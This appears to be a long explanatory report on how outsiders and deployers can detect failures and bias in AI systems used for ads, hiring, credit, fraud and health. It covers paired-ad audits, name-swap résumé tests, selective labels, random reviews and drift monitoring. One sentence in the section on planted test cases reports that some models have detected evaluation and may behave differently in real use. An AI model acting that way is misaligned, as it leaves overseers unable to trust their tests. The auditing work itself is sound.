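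The tax study depended on the government's cooperation, and its researchers included IRS and Treasury staff. They saw how the IRS selects returns for audit but could not publish details that might help people avoid one. Accounting Today's *Study finds Black Americans more likely to face IRS tax audits* links their access to President Biden's executive order requiring agencies to assess their effects on racial equity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so an outside team that wanted to repeat the study now would need another reason for the government to give it access.

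Freedom of information laws let outsiders request records, but judging by Lighthouse's 100 requests, they often get little in return. The laws also apply only to public bodies, so a journalist cannot use them to demand the files of a private employer or bank.

Even members of parliament may not get the figures they ask for. In October 2026, a British MP asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of the referrals were upheld and how the rates differed between protected groups, the comparison that exposed the racial gap in US tax audits. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply, which stated that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the requested rates. The word "directly" leaves open whether a model flags claims for an employee who then refers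 them.

### The systems that nobody has examined

All of these systems had serious faults, but this is weak evidence of how common such faults are. Researchers are more likely to examine a system they already suspect, and a finding of bias attracts more attention than a finding that a model works well. Both tendencies would make embedded AI look worse than it is. But an organisation that expects a bad result has reason to refuse access, as the unpublished audits of hiring software in New York suggest. The systems that remain closed could therefore be worse than the ones in the table.

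Nobody can tell from the published cases which effect is larger. More audits of the same kind would not settle it, because they would still cover only systems that someone had a reason to examine and permission to open. The IRS has the same problem with taxpayers, so it audits some of them at random. These random audits made up about 2% of its audits for the 2014 tax year. A regulator could likewise draw scoring models at random from a register of deployed systems and require the deployers to provide their records. The share of sampled models that failed would then be an estimate of the failure rate across the whole register, including systems that nobody had complained about.

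## What can outsiders test without access to the system?

Most researchers and journalists can't force a deployer to hand over its records, but they can give a system their own inputs and compare the results. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed this method in the 1970s to measure racial discrimination by landlords. Other researchers later sent employers pairs of equivalent job applications, one under a name like Emily and one under a name like Lakisha, and counted the replies. An applicant who hears nothing back can't tell why, but a researcher who has sent thousands of applications under each name can compare the reply rates.

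*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed doing the same to internet platforms. One design it considered, reading the code, needs the company's help. The table covers the main designs that do not need it.

| Design | What the auditor holds constant | What the auditor cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Matched applications that differ in one trait | Qualifications, wording and the job | Why the system treated them differently, or the effect of traits the auditor did not vary |
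| Automated accounts posing as users | The account's history, apart from the trait under test | Whether real people with longer and messier histories get the same treatment |
| Repeated queries | The question or the page requested | What other users see, and why results differ |
| Data donated by real users | Nothing, since people use the system as they normally would | What caused any differences, and what happened to people who did not take part |

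Matched applications and automated accounts are experiments. The auditor decides who has which trait, so a consistent difference in treatment must come from the trait or from something the system associates with it. Donated data show what happens to real people but don't establish the cause. If poorer users get worse search results, the search engine may be treating them differently, or they may be searching for different things. The volunteers must also include enough people from the group that the system treats badly, and Sandvig and colleagues expected recruiting such a sample to be expensive. They also suggested using browser plug-ins to record what people see, because asking them is unreliable.

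They preferred to pay or recruit many human testers. Testers can pretend to have a different income or illness, which people donating their real data cannot do. A person with an ordinary account is also less likely than a program to break a platform's rules.

### Job ads that people never saw

Advertising suits testing by outsiders because anyone can buy an ad, and the platform then reports roughly who saw it. The people affected are unlikely to complain, because a woman who never sees an ad for a lumber industry job does not know it exists. The employer may not know that the platform showed the ad mostly to men.

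An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, a budget and a goal such as clicks. Whenever someone in that audience opens the site, Facebook holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach them. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also weighs how relevant it predicts each ad will be to that person. If an ad reaches mostly men, the cause could be the advertiser's targeting, the mix of people online, competing bids or Facebook's predictions.

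To separate these causes, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. They first ran identical ads with different budgets, all targeted at the same audience. The people reached by the ads with very low budgets were over 55% male, while those reached by the ads with high budgets were under 45% male. A plausible reason is that other advertisers bid more for women, so a small budget reaches mostly men even if nobody intends it to.

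The researchers then kept the targeting the same and changed the content. An ad about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and one about cosmetics an audience that was over 90% female. To test whether Facebook was adjusting delivery based on who clicked, they made the pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the "male" and "female" pictures differently. Its software had apparently classified the images and predicted who would like them before any person reacted.

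Ads for real jobs had the same problem. In the most extreme cases, ads with identical targeting reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Ali and colleagues point out that these figures describe their own ads and not job ads in general. But they chose only a small set of ads, so they are unlikely to have found a rare exception by chance.

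### How paired ads work

An uneven audience for a job ad is not necessarily discriminatory, because US law lets employers take real qualifications into account. Facebook could therefore have replied that lumber work and supermarket work suit different people. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed this objection by advertising two jobs with nearly the same requirements. One was delivering pizza for Domino's, whose drivers were 98% male, and the other was delivering groceries for Instacart, more than half of whose drivers were female. Both ads ran at the same time, targeted the same audience, and used neutral wording and pictures.

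Suppose that a share *o* of the qualified people online that day are women. If the platform ignores sex and anything that stands in for it, women should make up about *o* of the audience for each ad. The researchers can't observe *o*, but they don't need to. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of women who saw the two ads, then *s*₁ − *s*₂ should be close to zero whatever *o* is. A football match that draws men away from Facebook, or a rival advertiser that pays more for women, affects both ads equally. What remains is the platform's own choice. To judge whether a difference could be chance, they calculated

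Z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *s* is the share of women in both audiences combined and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of times the platform showed each ad. A Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For example, if women receive 50% of 1,000 showings of the Instacart ad and 44% of 1,000 showings of the Domino's ad, Z is 2.7, which is clear evidence of a skew. With 340 showings of each ad, the same six-point gap gives a Z of only 1.6.

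LinkedIn tells advertisers which counties an ad's viewers were in, but not how many of them were women. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of men from half the state's counties and women from the other half, which let them infer each viewer's sex from the county. In other runs they swapped the two halves, so that differences between counties would not be mistaken for differences between men and women.

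Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, and the difference was significant. The researchers found no significant skew on LinkedIn. This makes the Facebook result more convincing, since a fault in the method would probably have affected both platforms. The LinkedIn result does not prove that delivery there was even, because a moderate skew could easily go undetected in the ads with the fewest showings. Every ad had at least 340 showings, and many had several thousand. The test also assumes that the showings are independent, which only the platform can check.

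### What Meta changed

These audits had an effect without a complaint from anyone who had missed an ad. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) reports that they supported legal action against Meta, Facebook's owner. In 2023, after a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta introduced a system that compares the audience for a housing ad with the audience for all ads over the previous 30 days. If the shares of men and women, or of racial groups, differ too much between the two audiences, the system adjusts its bids for the advertiser. Meta later extended the system to ads for jobs and credit.

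Imana and colleagues then tested education ads, which the new system did not cover. They paired for-profit colleges with public ones because Black students made up 25% of students at for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges. For-profit colleges have also faced accusations of targeting racial minorities, and some of their graduates do badly financially, so showing people these ads too often can harm them. The researchers chose colleges that offered online, part-time degrees and admitted about half or more of their applicants, so that location and grades would matter less.

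Meta showed the for-profit colleges' ads to relatively more Black users, and the difference was significant for two of the three pairs. The skew grew when the researchers replaced the neutral pictures with pictures like those in the colleges' own ads. Some of the skew might reflect how well people knew a college's name, an effect the researchers could reduce but not eliminate. Even so, Meta had corrected its delivery only in the areas its new system covered, and the next area tested had the same kind of fault.

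Outsiders also need to check whether a correction works. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) used paired ads to test Meta's new system for reducing discrimination. Until then, the only known outside check had come from a reviewer who received Meta's own compliance reports. The paper also cites an audit that found demographic bias had persisted in Meta's tools for finding similar audiences despite a 2019 settlement.

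### Résumés that differ only in the name

Hiring software has failed such tests before. In 2018 the journalist Jeffrey Dastin reported that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports that Wilson and Caliskan (2024) applied the matched-application method to résumé screening with language models and found many of the same race and gender disparities seen in older hiring algorithms. Also in 2024, An and coauthors found that changing only the name in a prompt could change a model's hiring decision.

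*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that the direction of hiring bias reversed across model generations. It covers 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent frontier models, with 24,024 paired tests of race for each model. For 13 of them it also includes 48,048 paired tests of gender. Only one model favoured White-sounding names, and it also favoured male names. Models that favoured Black-sounding names tended to favour female ones. An employer that switched to a newer model might therefore have reversed the bias in its hiring without anyone noticing, and an auditor who looked only for bias against Black applicants would have missed most of what these tests found.

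In the audits that New York City requires of employers, one group's lower pass rate could reflect real differences between applicants. Testing with résumés that are identical except for the names removes that ambiguity. But a model that gives every applicant the same score would treat Emily and Lakisha equally and still be useless for choosing between candidates. This is a good reason to test competence together with bias, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) does. Names are also imperfect signals of race because they can suggest a person's age or class, and the model may respond to either.

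The larger problem is that an employer's installed system may behave differently from the model inside it. The employer may remove names before applications reach the model, write its own instructions, combine the model's score with a skills test or have a recruiter reread everything. Suppose a model scores the same résumé one point lower out of 100 when the name is Lakisha instead of Emily. If the employer rejects only applicants below 40 and nearly everyone scores above 60, the bias changes almost no decisions. But if a recruiter reads only the top 30 of 400 applications and 20 applicants are within a point of the cut-off, the name could decide whose application gets read. An outsider with access only to the model can measure the one-point difference but can't tell which of these ways an employer uses the score.

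Matched tests also find only what someone thought to vary. An auditor could discover that a model misreads unusual career histories by giving one of two otherwise identical applicants six years in the merchant navy. But few auditors would think to try this without a reason to suspect a problem. Race and gender get most of the attention because the law protects them and decades of research give grounds for suspicion. A fault that affects sailors or former carers could go undiscovered for years.

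### How many applications does a test need?

To test the installed system, the auditor has to apply for real jobs, which takes far more work than sending prompts to a model. Suppose that employers call back 10% of applicants with one kind of name and 8% of otherwise identical applicants with another. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it exists. The number of applications needed in each group is approximately

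*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the callback rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. This gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

or about 6,400 applications in total. The number is very sensitive to the size of the gap. A fall from 10% to 5% would take only about 430 applications in each group, while a fall from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500. Low callback rates make the test harder still. If employers call back 2% of one group and 1.6% of the other, which is also a fall of one fifth, the auditor needs about 17,300 in each group.

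Sending both applications to the same job can greatly reduce the number of applications needed, because some employers call almost everyone and others call nobody. Suppose that 7% of employers call both applicants, 3% call only the first and 1% call only the second. The callback rates are then 10% and 8%, but only the 4% of jobs where the outcomes differ affect the comparison. About 780 pairs would be enough, or 1,560 applications instead of the 6,400 needed if each went to a different job. But a recruiter, or the software, may notice two suspiciously similar résumés.

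Even 780 pairs are too many for testing most individual employers. At one pair per job, an employer that advertises 20 jobs a year would take 39 years to test. An auditor can combine many employers, but the average may hide one very unfair employer among many fair ones. If the employers use different software, the auditor also learns little about any particular product. Callbacks depend on both the software and the recruiter, so an auditor who doesn't know which employers use a model may find discrimination without being able to tell whether AI contributed to it.

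Tests of a language model alone are not limited by the number of available jobs. With 24,024 pairs and the same 4% of differing outcomes, an auditor could detect a gap of less than 0.4 percentage points. The risk then is that a difference too small to affect many people looks important because it is statistically significant.

### Search results and AI-written answers

Biased rankings existed before the web. In the 1960s American Airlines launched SABRE, a booking system that travel agents came to use for many airlines' flights. The airline's employees learned that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and they adjusted the ranking to favour American's own flights. Travel agents and competitors eventually noticed that the top result was often longer and more expensive than others further down. Sandvig and colleagues recount that the airline's president told Congress it had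 built the system for this preferential display. In 1984 regulators required booking systems to tell anyone who asked how they ranked flights.

Travel agents could discover the bias because worse flights appeared above better ones on the same screen. Bias is harder to notice when the top result is good enough. In 2010 the researcher Benjamin Edelman found that Google Health always came first in his Google searches for health-related words, although Google had said that it did not write such rules into its rankings. Someone looking up a symptom could have been satisfied with the page, but the bias harmed other health websites, which could not easily tell whether their lower ranking was fair. Edelman could find the pattern by repeating searches. After the publicity, Google stopped returning its own pages first.

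AI-written answers at the top of a search page are easier to check than rankings in one respect: an auditor can ask questions with known answers, whereas a ranking usually has no known correct order to compare against. But the same question may get a different answer each time. If an answer is wrong 5% of the time, the auditor has to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. The auditor also has to guess what people really ask, because a high score on questions about capital cities is weak evidence that the system can correctly tell someone whether two medicines are safe together.

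Repeated queries cannot show whether readers check an answer against its sources, which largely determines how much harm a wrong answer does. To measure this, researchers need to know what people click on after reading. They could ask volunteers to donate their browsing records, although people who know they are being recorded may check more carefully than usual. The search company's own logs are a better record.

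### The cost to other people

Fake applications waste the time of people who have done nothing wrong. If a recruiter spends two minutes on each of 6,400 applications, that takes about 213 hours. Software that screens out most applications would reduce this time, but a fictitious applicant who gets into the recruiter's top 30 pushes out a real one. The auditor can't ask the employer's permission without spoiling the test, and academics have generally accepted testing without permission only when the question is important enough. In 2001 a Columbia University professor studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants, falsely claiming to have had food poisoning. The dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and about two dozen restaurant owners sued.

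For many systems, outsiders cannot submit their own test cases. They can buy an ad or apply for a job, but they can't admit an imaginary patient to a hospital to see whether its sepsis model raises an alert, and filing false tax returns to see which ones get audited would be a crime.

Platforms' terms of service also often ban methods that auditors use, such as fake accounts and scraping (using a program to collect web pages). Sandvig and colleagues reported in 2014 that one of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court read that law more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but a platform can still close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

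Researchers also depend on tools that companies can withdraw. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter, now X, ended free research access to its data in 2023 and how Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, in 2024. The paired-ad audits have the same weakness, because they can measure race only while Meta reports where an ad's viewers live. If Meta stopped, researchers would have to find another method.

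An audit may be impossible to repeat exactly, even with permission. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *Auditing Algorithms* that what an algorithm selects for people changes constantly and soon disappears. If one team finds bias and a second team finds none a year later, the first team may have been wrong, or the company may have changed the system. If the first team saved every input and output, others could check its calculations, but they could not test the original system again.

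### Europe's right of access to data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to some of the data they would otherwise have to collect from outside. It applies to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. These include Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026. Under Article 40, researchers request public data directly from the platform, but they need a national regulator's approval to get internal data.

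In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). That December it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms prohibited researchers from scraping public information (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

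Access to internal data has been much slower. Catalina Goanta, who wrote an account of one rejected request with Adriana Iamnitchi, applied with two colleagues on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a failed request for data on how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The researchers asked for internal moderation guidelines and reported posts, among other things. Ireland's regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria. The researchers acknowledge their own mistakes. For example, they failed to prove that they worked at universities because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They had also treated the request like a grant application, when it was a legal procedure that needed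 lawyers, data protection officers and security specialists.

Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for access to platform data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers must apply separately for each platform, meet formal security standards and show that the data are not available elsewhere. Most of the platforms have their European base in Ireland, so a single regulator handles most of the applications.

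Some of this caution is reasonable, because internal data can include private messages or reports of abuse, and the procedure is only a year old. If regulators begin to approve requests, researchers could ask a search company how often people open the sources behind an AI-written answer, or ask LinkedIn who sees which job ads. But they are allowed to study only risks to society as a whole, such as discrimination or harm to elections, and only on the very largest services. An employer with 400 applicants and the bank with its credit-scoring model are both far below the size threshold.

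## How can a deployer find failures without waiting for complaints?

The employer and the bank already have the applications, scores and decisions that outsiders struggle to get. But they don't know what would have happened if they had decided differently. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends the money. An email provider can see whether people read the messages in their inboxes, but not whether they would have wanted the ones it deleted.

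Lakkaraju and coauthors gave this difficulty its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example was bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only by releasing them. Medical researchers knew about the problem earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to 1983, when Begg and Greenes studied tests whose results doctors had confirmed only in selected patients.

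Suppose a bank's model approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 300 of the 6,000 (5%) default. The bank's records would look the same whether 1,000 or 3,000 of the 4,000 rejected applicants would have repaid. If the bank then raises its cut-off and rejects another 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom would have defaulted, its default rate falls to 200 in 5,000, or 4%. The model appears to have improved, although the bank has lost 900 customers who would have repaid.

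The same gap can corrupt the next model. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that the outcome for a candidate no recruiter saw is missing, not negative. If a supplier trains a new model on old hiring records and labels everyone who wasn't interviewed as unsuitable, the applicant ranked 212th becomes an example of a bad candidate.

Lakkaraju and coauthors got around the problem by using differences between judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter ones would have jailed, which shows how those defendants behave after release. An employer that applies one model with one cut-off has no such differences to use, so it has to get the missing information in other ways.

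### Rereading a random sample

The simplest way is to have people reread some of the rejected applications. A computer should draw these at random from all the rejections in a period, because staff would tend to pick the interesting ones. The reviewers should not see the model's score. Mixing in some accepted applications also helps, because the reviewers then don't know which decision they are checking.

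If 1% of rejections are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen rejections contain no mistake is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 299 rejections, so reviewing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If reviewers find no mistakes in *n* rejections, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, or about 1% for 300 rejections.

| Share of rejections that are wrong | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at 10 minutes each |
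|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |

Measuring the rate of wrongful rejections takes more work than finding one. If reviewers find three in 300 files, that suggests a rate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. The total number of rejections hardly matters once it is large, so a bank with 4 million needs about as many reviews as one with 40,000. A small employer may have to read a much larger share of its files. If four of its 370 rejections were wrong, it would have to read about 195 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

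Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 90% of wrongful rejections but object to 2% of correct ones. If 1% of rejections are wrong, fewer than a third of their objections will be justified, so a second person should independently read the files they object to.

A deployer can find more mistakes with the same number of reviews by checking more of the cases where mistakes are likely. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli (2026) develops a method for systems with very low error rates. The deployer divides the cases into groups, samples the suspicious ones more heavily, and corrects for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall error rate. For example, 10,000 of a bank's 100,000 rejections might be close to the cut-off, with 5% of them wrong, while only 0.1% of the other 90,000 are wrong. A random sample of 300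 would find about two mistakes. If the bank instead reviews 200 files from near the cut-off and 100 from the rest, it will find about ten, and the standard error of its estimate will fall from 0.44 to 0.32 percentage points.

Checking only the borderline cases would be a mistake. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) discusses methods that choose the cases a model is least certain about, since models often do badly on them. But a model may be quite certain when it misreads an unusual career, and an applicant ranked 212th out of 400 is nowhere near a cut-off of 30. In the bank's example, each file from the larger group stands for 900 others, so one mistake there should worry the bank more than several near the cut-off.

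Rereading works well for mistakes that are visible in the file, but it can't reveal how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. It can also miss a badly chosen goal. For example, a reviewer who checked whether the hospital health score had predicted patients' costs correctly would have found little wrong with it.

### Letting a few rejections through

Stripe, which processes card payments for online shops, needed to know how often its fraud model was wrong. The model blocked payments that scored above 50, so nobody could tell whether those payments would have been fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes letting a random 5% of them through and checking which ones the cardholders dispute.

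In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through as an experiment, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which suggests that 80,000 of the 100,000 are. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through as usual, so the model identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. The experiment also suggests that 20,000 of the high-scoring payments are legitimate. Without it, Stripe would learn of these only if the customers or shops complained.

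Stripe's better version lets through a larger share of payments just above the cut-off and very few at the top. Letting the same share through at every score would be wasteful, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent. Each payment let through is then weighted by one divided by its chance of getting through, so a payment with a 1% chance counts as 100 payments. A company can set a budget for the resulting fraud losses, such as $10,000 a month. With a smaller budget, it lets fewer payments through and gets a less certain estimate.

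The experiment also gives the next model better training data. If Stripe trained only on payments it had not blocked, the data would contain too little fraud, and new models would lose the ability to detect it, according to the description of a Stripe talk at a PyData conference.

A South African small-loan company ran a similar experiment with 787 applicants whom it had rejected but whom its loan officers did not consider hopeless. It chose some of them at random and encouraged staff to reconsider them. J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa* reports that branches offered loans to 53% of those chosen. Lending to these applicants was profitable, but less profitable than the company's usual business. Six to twelve months later, the applicants chosen for reconsideration were doing better on employment and income than those who were not. At least some of the original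 rejections were therefore mistakes.

*Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender near Manila whose scoring model separated marginal applicants from good and bad ones. The marginal applicants got a loan with a preset probability. Both lenders concentrated on borderline cases, so their results are of little use for finding mistakes further down the ranking.

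Random acceptance can also hurt people. Most of the South African loans carried interest of 200% a year, and men who received a second look reported more stress, though fewer symptoms of depression. A borrower who can't repay may be worse off than if the lender had refused. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests offering a very small loan or a card with a low limit first. This limits the damage but provides weaker evidence, because some people will repay a small loan and default on a large one.

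The acceptable risk depends on the use. An employer can interview a few randomly chosen rejected applicants, which takes an hour each, but it would have to hire some of them to learn how they perform. An email provider should not deliver suspected phishing messages to people who might click on them. Randomly checking a welfare fraud model means investigating people whom nobody suspects, as the IRS does in its random tax audits.

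### Planting test cases

Airports test their baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A deployer can similarly test its live system by giving it invented cases with known answers.

An employer could run the merchant navy test on its own system by altering the application of someone it hired and rates highly, then submitting it through the normal web page. If the original ranks 12th and the altered version 212th, the employer has found a fault. It should keep a separate list of the test applications so that staff can remove them before they displace a real applicant or end up in training data. Unlike an outside auditor, the employer tests the whole system at once, including its own settings and cut-off, and does not waste an unsuspecting recruiter's time.

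Running the same 200 cases every night would also reveal whether the supplier had changed the model without telling anyone. This costs very little, but it finds only faults that somebody thought to test for. A high pass rate on invented cases is also weak evidence about real ones, which are usually messier. Rao and colleagues also mention that some models have detected that they were being evaluated and may behave differently in real use. Test cases should therefore arrive through the same channel as real cases and look like them.

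### Following cases to their outcomes

Once outcomes are known, the deployer can compare them with the model's earlier scores. To make this possible, it needs to save each score with the date, the decision and the model version, and decide in advance which outcome to check and when. Hospitals that had kept their scores could test Epic's sepsis model this way.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. A bank that replaced its loan model every year would often be judging a model it no longer used.

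A quicker check may be good enough. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies recommend comparing an AI tool's output with the radiologist's final report. This will reveal many disagreements, but if the radiologist saw the AI's output first and accepted a mistake in it, the two will match and the comparison will miss the mistake.

A deployer can sometimes check a rejection against what the person did later. A bank could ask a credit agency whether an applicant it refused got a similar loan from another lender and repaid it. Sardine, which sells fraud detection software, suggests tracking blocked customers who return and behave honestly. Such cases prove that some rejections were wrong, but they are a poor guide to how many, because a person accepted by another bank was probably a better risk than the average person the first bank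 refused.

### How the FDA looks for harm from medicines

The FDA tracks drug outcomes nationwide. Most harmful drug reactions go unreported, and a 2007 law required the agency to build an active system for finding risks in medicines already on sale. The FDA announced in 2016 that this system, called Sentinel, was fully operational.

By April 2024 Sentinel covered 128.7 million people whose insurers were still adding new data, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). The insurers keep control of their patients' records but convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question, the operations centre sends every insurer the same program. Each insurer runs it on its own data and returns summary results, which the centre combines. This lets the FDA count a diagnosis among everyone who took a drug, whether or not any doctor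 suspected a connection.

Even so, the question often begins with a report. After finding one published case of a baby who developed severe low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker, FDA staff used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often they had low blood sugar. Together with evidence from other sources, the results led the FDA to change the safety information for all beta-blockers. Sentinel supplied the number of children exposed, the kind of denominator that AI incident databases lack.

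Sentinel can also search for harm without a prior suspicion. Software called TreeScan checks a wide range of diagnoses for any that are unusually common among new users of a drug. In a 2022 pilot, it flagged nausea, diarrhoea and abnormal weight loss in people taking semaglutide. The FDA considered all three consistent with known effects or with the patients' other conditions. The Sentinel Operations Center reports that only two of these searches have produced alerts that the FDA investigated as possible new risks, and the FDA closed both investigations at an early stage. Drugs that have passed clinical trials may have few common side effects left to discover, or the search may not be sensitive enough to find them.

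According to FDA meeting minutes, the agency has completed 784 Sentinel analyses since 2016, and the regulatory results include 12 labelling changes and one product withdrawal. But the FDA can't answer many questions with Sentinel. According to a Sentinel System presentation (2024), the agency judged its main surveillance system insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021, often because insurance claims lack clinical detail.

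A similar network could work for hiring or credit. A regulator would send the same query to 200 employers, who would not have to share any applicant's file. The employers would first need to record which model assessed each person. An insurance claim identifies the drug, but an employer's files may not identify the software that ranked an application, let alone its version. Medical AI is a more natural place to start, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* is an early feasibility study of such a service.

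### Comparing groups and asking people

A deployer doesn't need to know any outcomes to compare how often its model accepts different groups. Comparing how often the model is wrong is much harder because the deployer sees the true outcomes only of people it accepted, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants in each of two groups, and 600 in each group would repay. It approves 500 people from group A, of whom 25 default, and 250 from group B, of whom 5 default. Among borrowers, the model seems to work better for group B, with a default rate of 2% compared with 5%. But the bank has rejected 355 people from group B who would have repaid, and only 125 from group A. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses predictions in place of the missing outcomes for rejected applicants. This helps only if the predictions are right for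 those applicants, who may differ from the bank's borrowers. The bank can check by approving a random few of the people it would otherwise reject.

These comparisons require data on race, disability or other characteristics that many deployers don't collect and that applicants may not want to give them. European law restricts the use of such data, but the AI Act allows some use, under strict conditions, to detect bias. An employer can keep applicants' answers away from recruiters and publish only totals. It can also estimate group membership, as the tax researchers did, but this introduces more error. Small groups are hard to assess either way. If a group accounts for 2% of rejections, a random sample of 300 rejections will contain about six of its members.

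Some failures are easiest to find by asking the people affected. The deployer can contact a random sample of everyone the system assessed, show them the main facts it extracted from their applications, and ask whether those facts are right. This works better than asking whether the AI treated them fairly, which few people could answer. An applicant with 12 years of experience will notice if the system recorded none, but is much less likely to notice if it recorded everything correctly and gave one fact too much weight.

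A low response rate can make such a survey uninformative. If an employer writes to 2,000 rejected applicants, 400 reply and 40 of them report a mistake, the rate among those who replied is 10%. Among all 2,000 it could be anywhere from 2% to 82%, depending on how many of the 1,600 who did not reply would also have reported one. Telephoning a random 100 of those 1,600 would narrow this range more than sending thousands of extra emails.

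### When the inputs look normal

Most commercial monitoring tools don't measure mistakes directly. They look for drift, which is a change in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the right answer. The tool saves a reference sample from a period when the model seemed to work and compares new data with it. A common measure in finance is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

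For example, a bank might divide its applicants into three income bands, which used to contain 50%, 30% and 20% of them. If the shares change to 30%, 30% and 40%, the population stability index is 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24. Many firms investigate when it exceeds 0.2.

The index can be stable even when the decisions are wrong. Suppose a large industry starts laying people off. The applicants have the same incomes, ages and debts as last year's, so the model gives them the same scores, but twice as many of them default. A tool that monitors only applications and scores can't detect this, because the layoffs don't change either one.

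Solozobov tested this on 1.37 million loans issued over 11 years. When Solozobov altered the applicants' data, the monitoring measures changed. When the relationship between applicants and defaults changed but the applicants' data did not, every measure stayed exactly the same. This had to happen because none of the measures used the outcomes, but it is a useful demonstration for anyone who treats normal readings as evidence of accuracy.

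Statistical tests for drift can also raise false alarms. Solozobov cites a study of supply chain models by Eck and coauthors in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. With enough data, even a trivial change in the applicants becomes statistically significant.

A deployer can also use the model's own confidence to estimate how many of its answers are right. A model that gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence in each should get about 900 right, provided its confidence is accurate. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that the confidence stops being accurate when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. This is when the deployer most needs a good estimate, but the method then typically overestimates how well the model is doing.

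Drift detection has a more basic limitation for embedded AI, because it compares the present with the past. The hospital health score was unfair for years, and a tool that took its first month as the reference would not have flagged it. Drift tools are still worth having because they are cheap and quickly detect problems such as a broken data feed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which included X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged, found that changes in accuracy were a poor guide to changes in the data, so a hospital should monitor both accuracy and data.

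### AI reviewers with human checks

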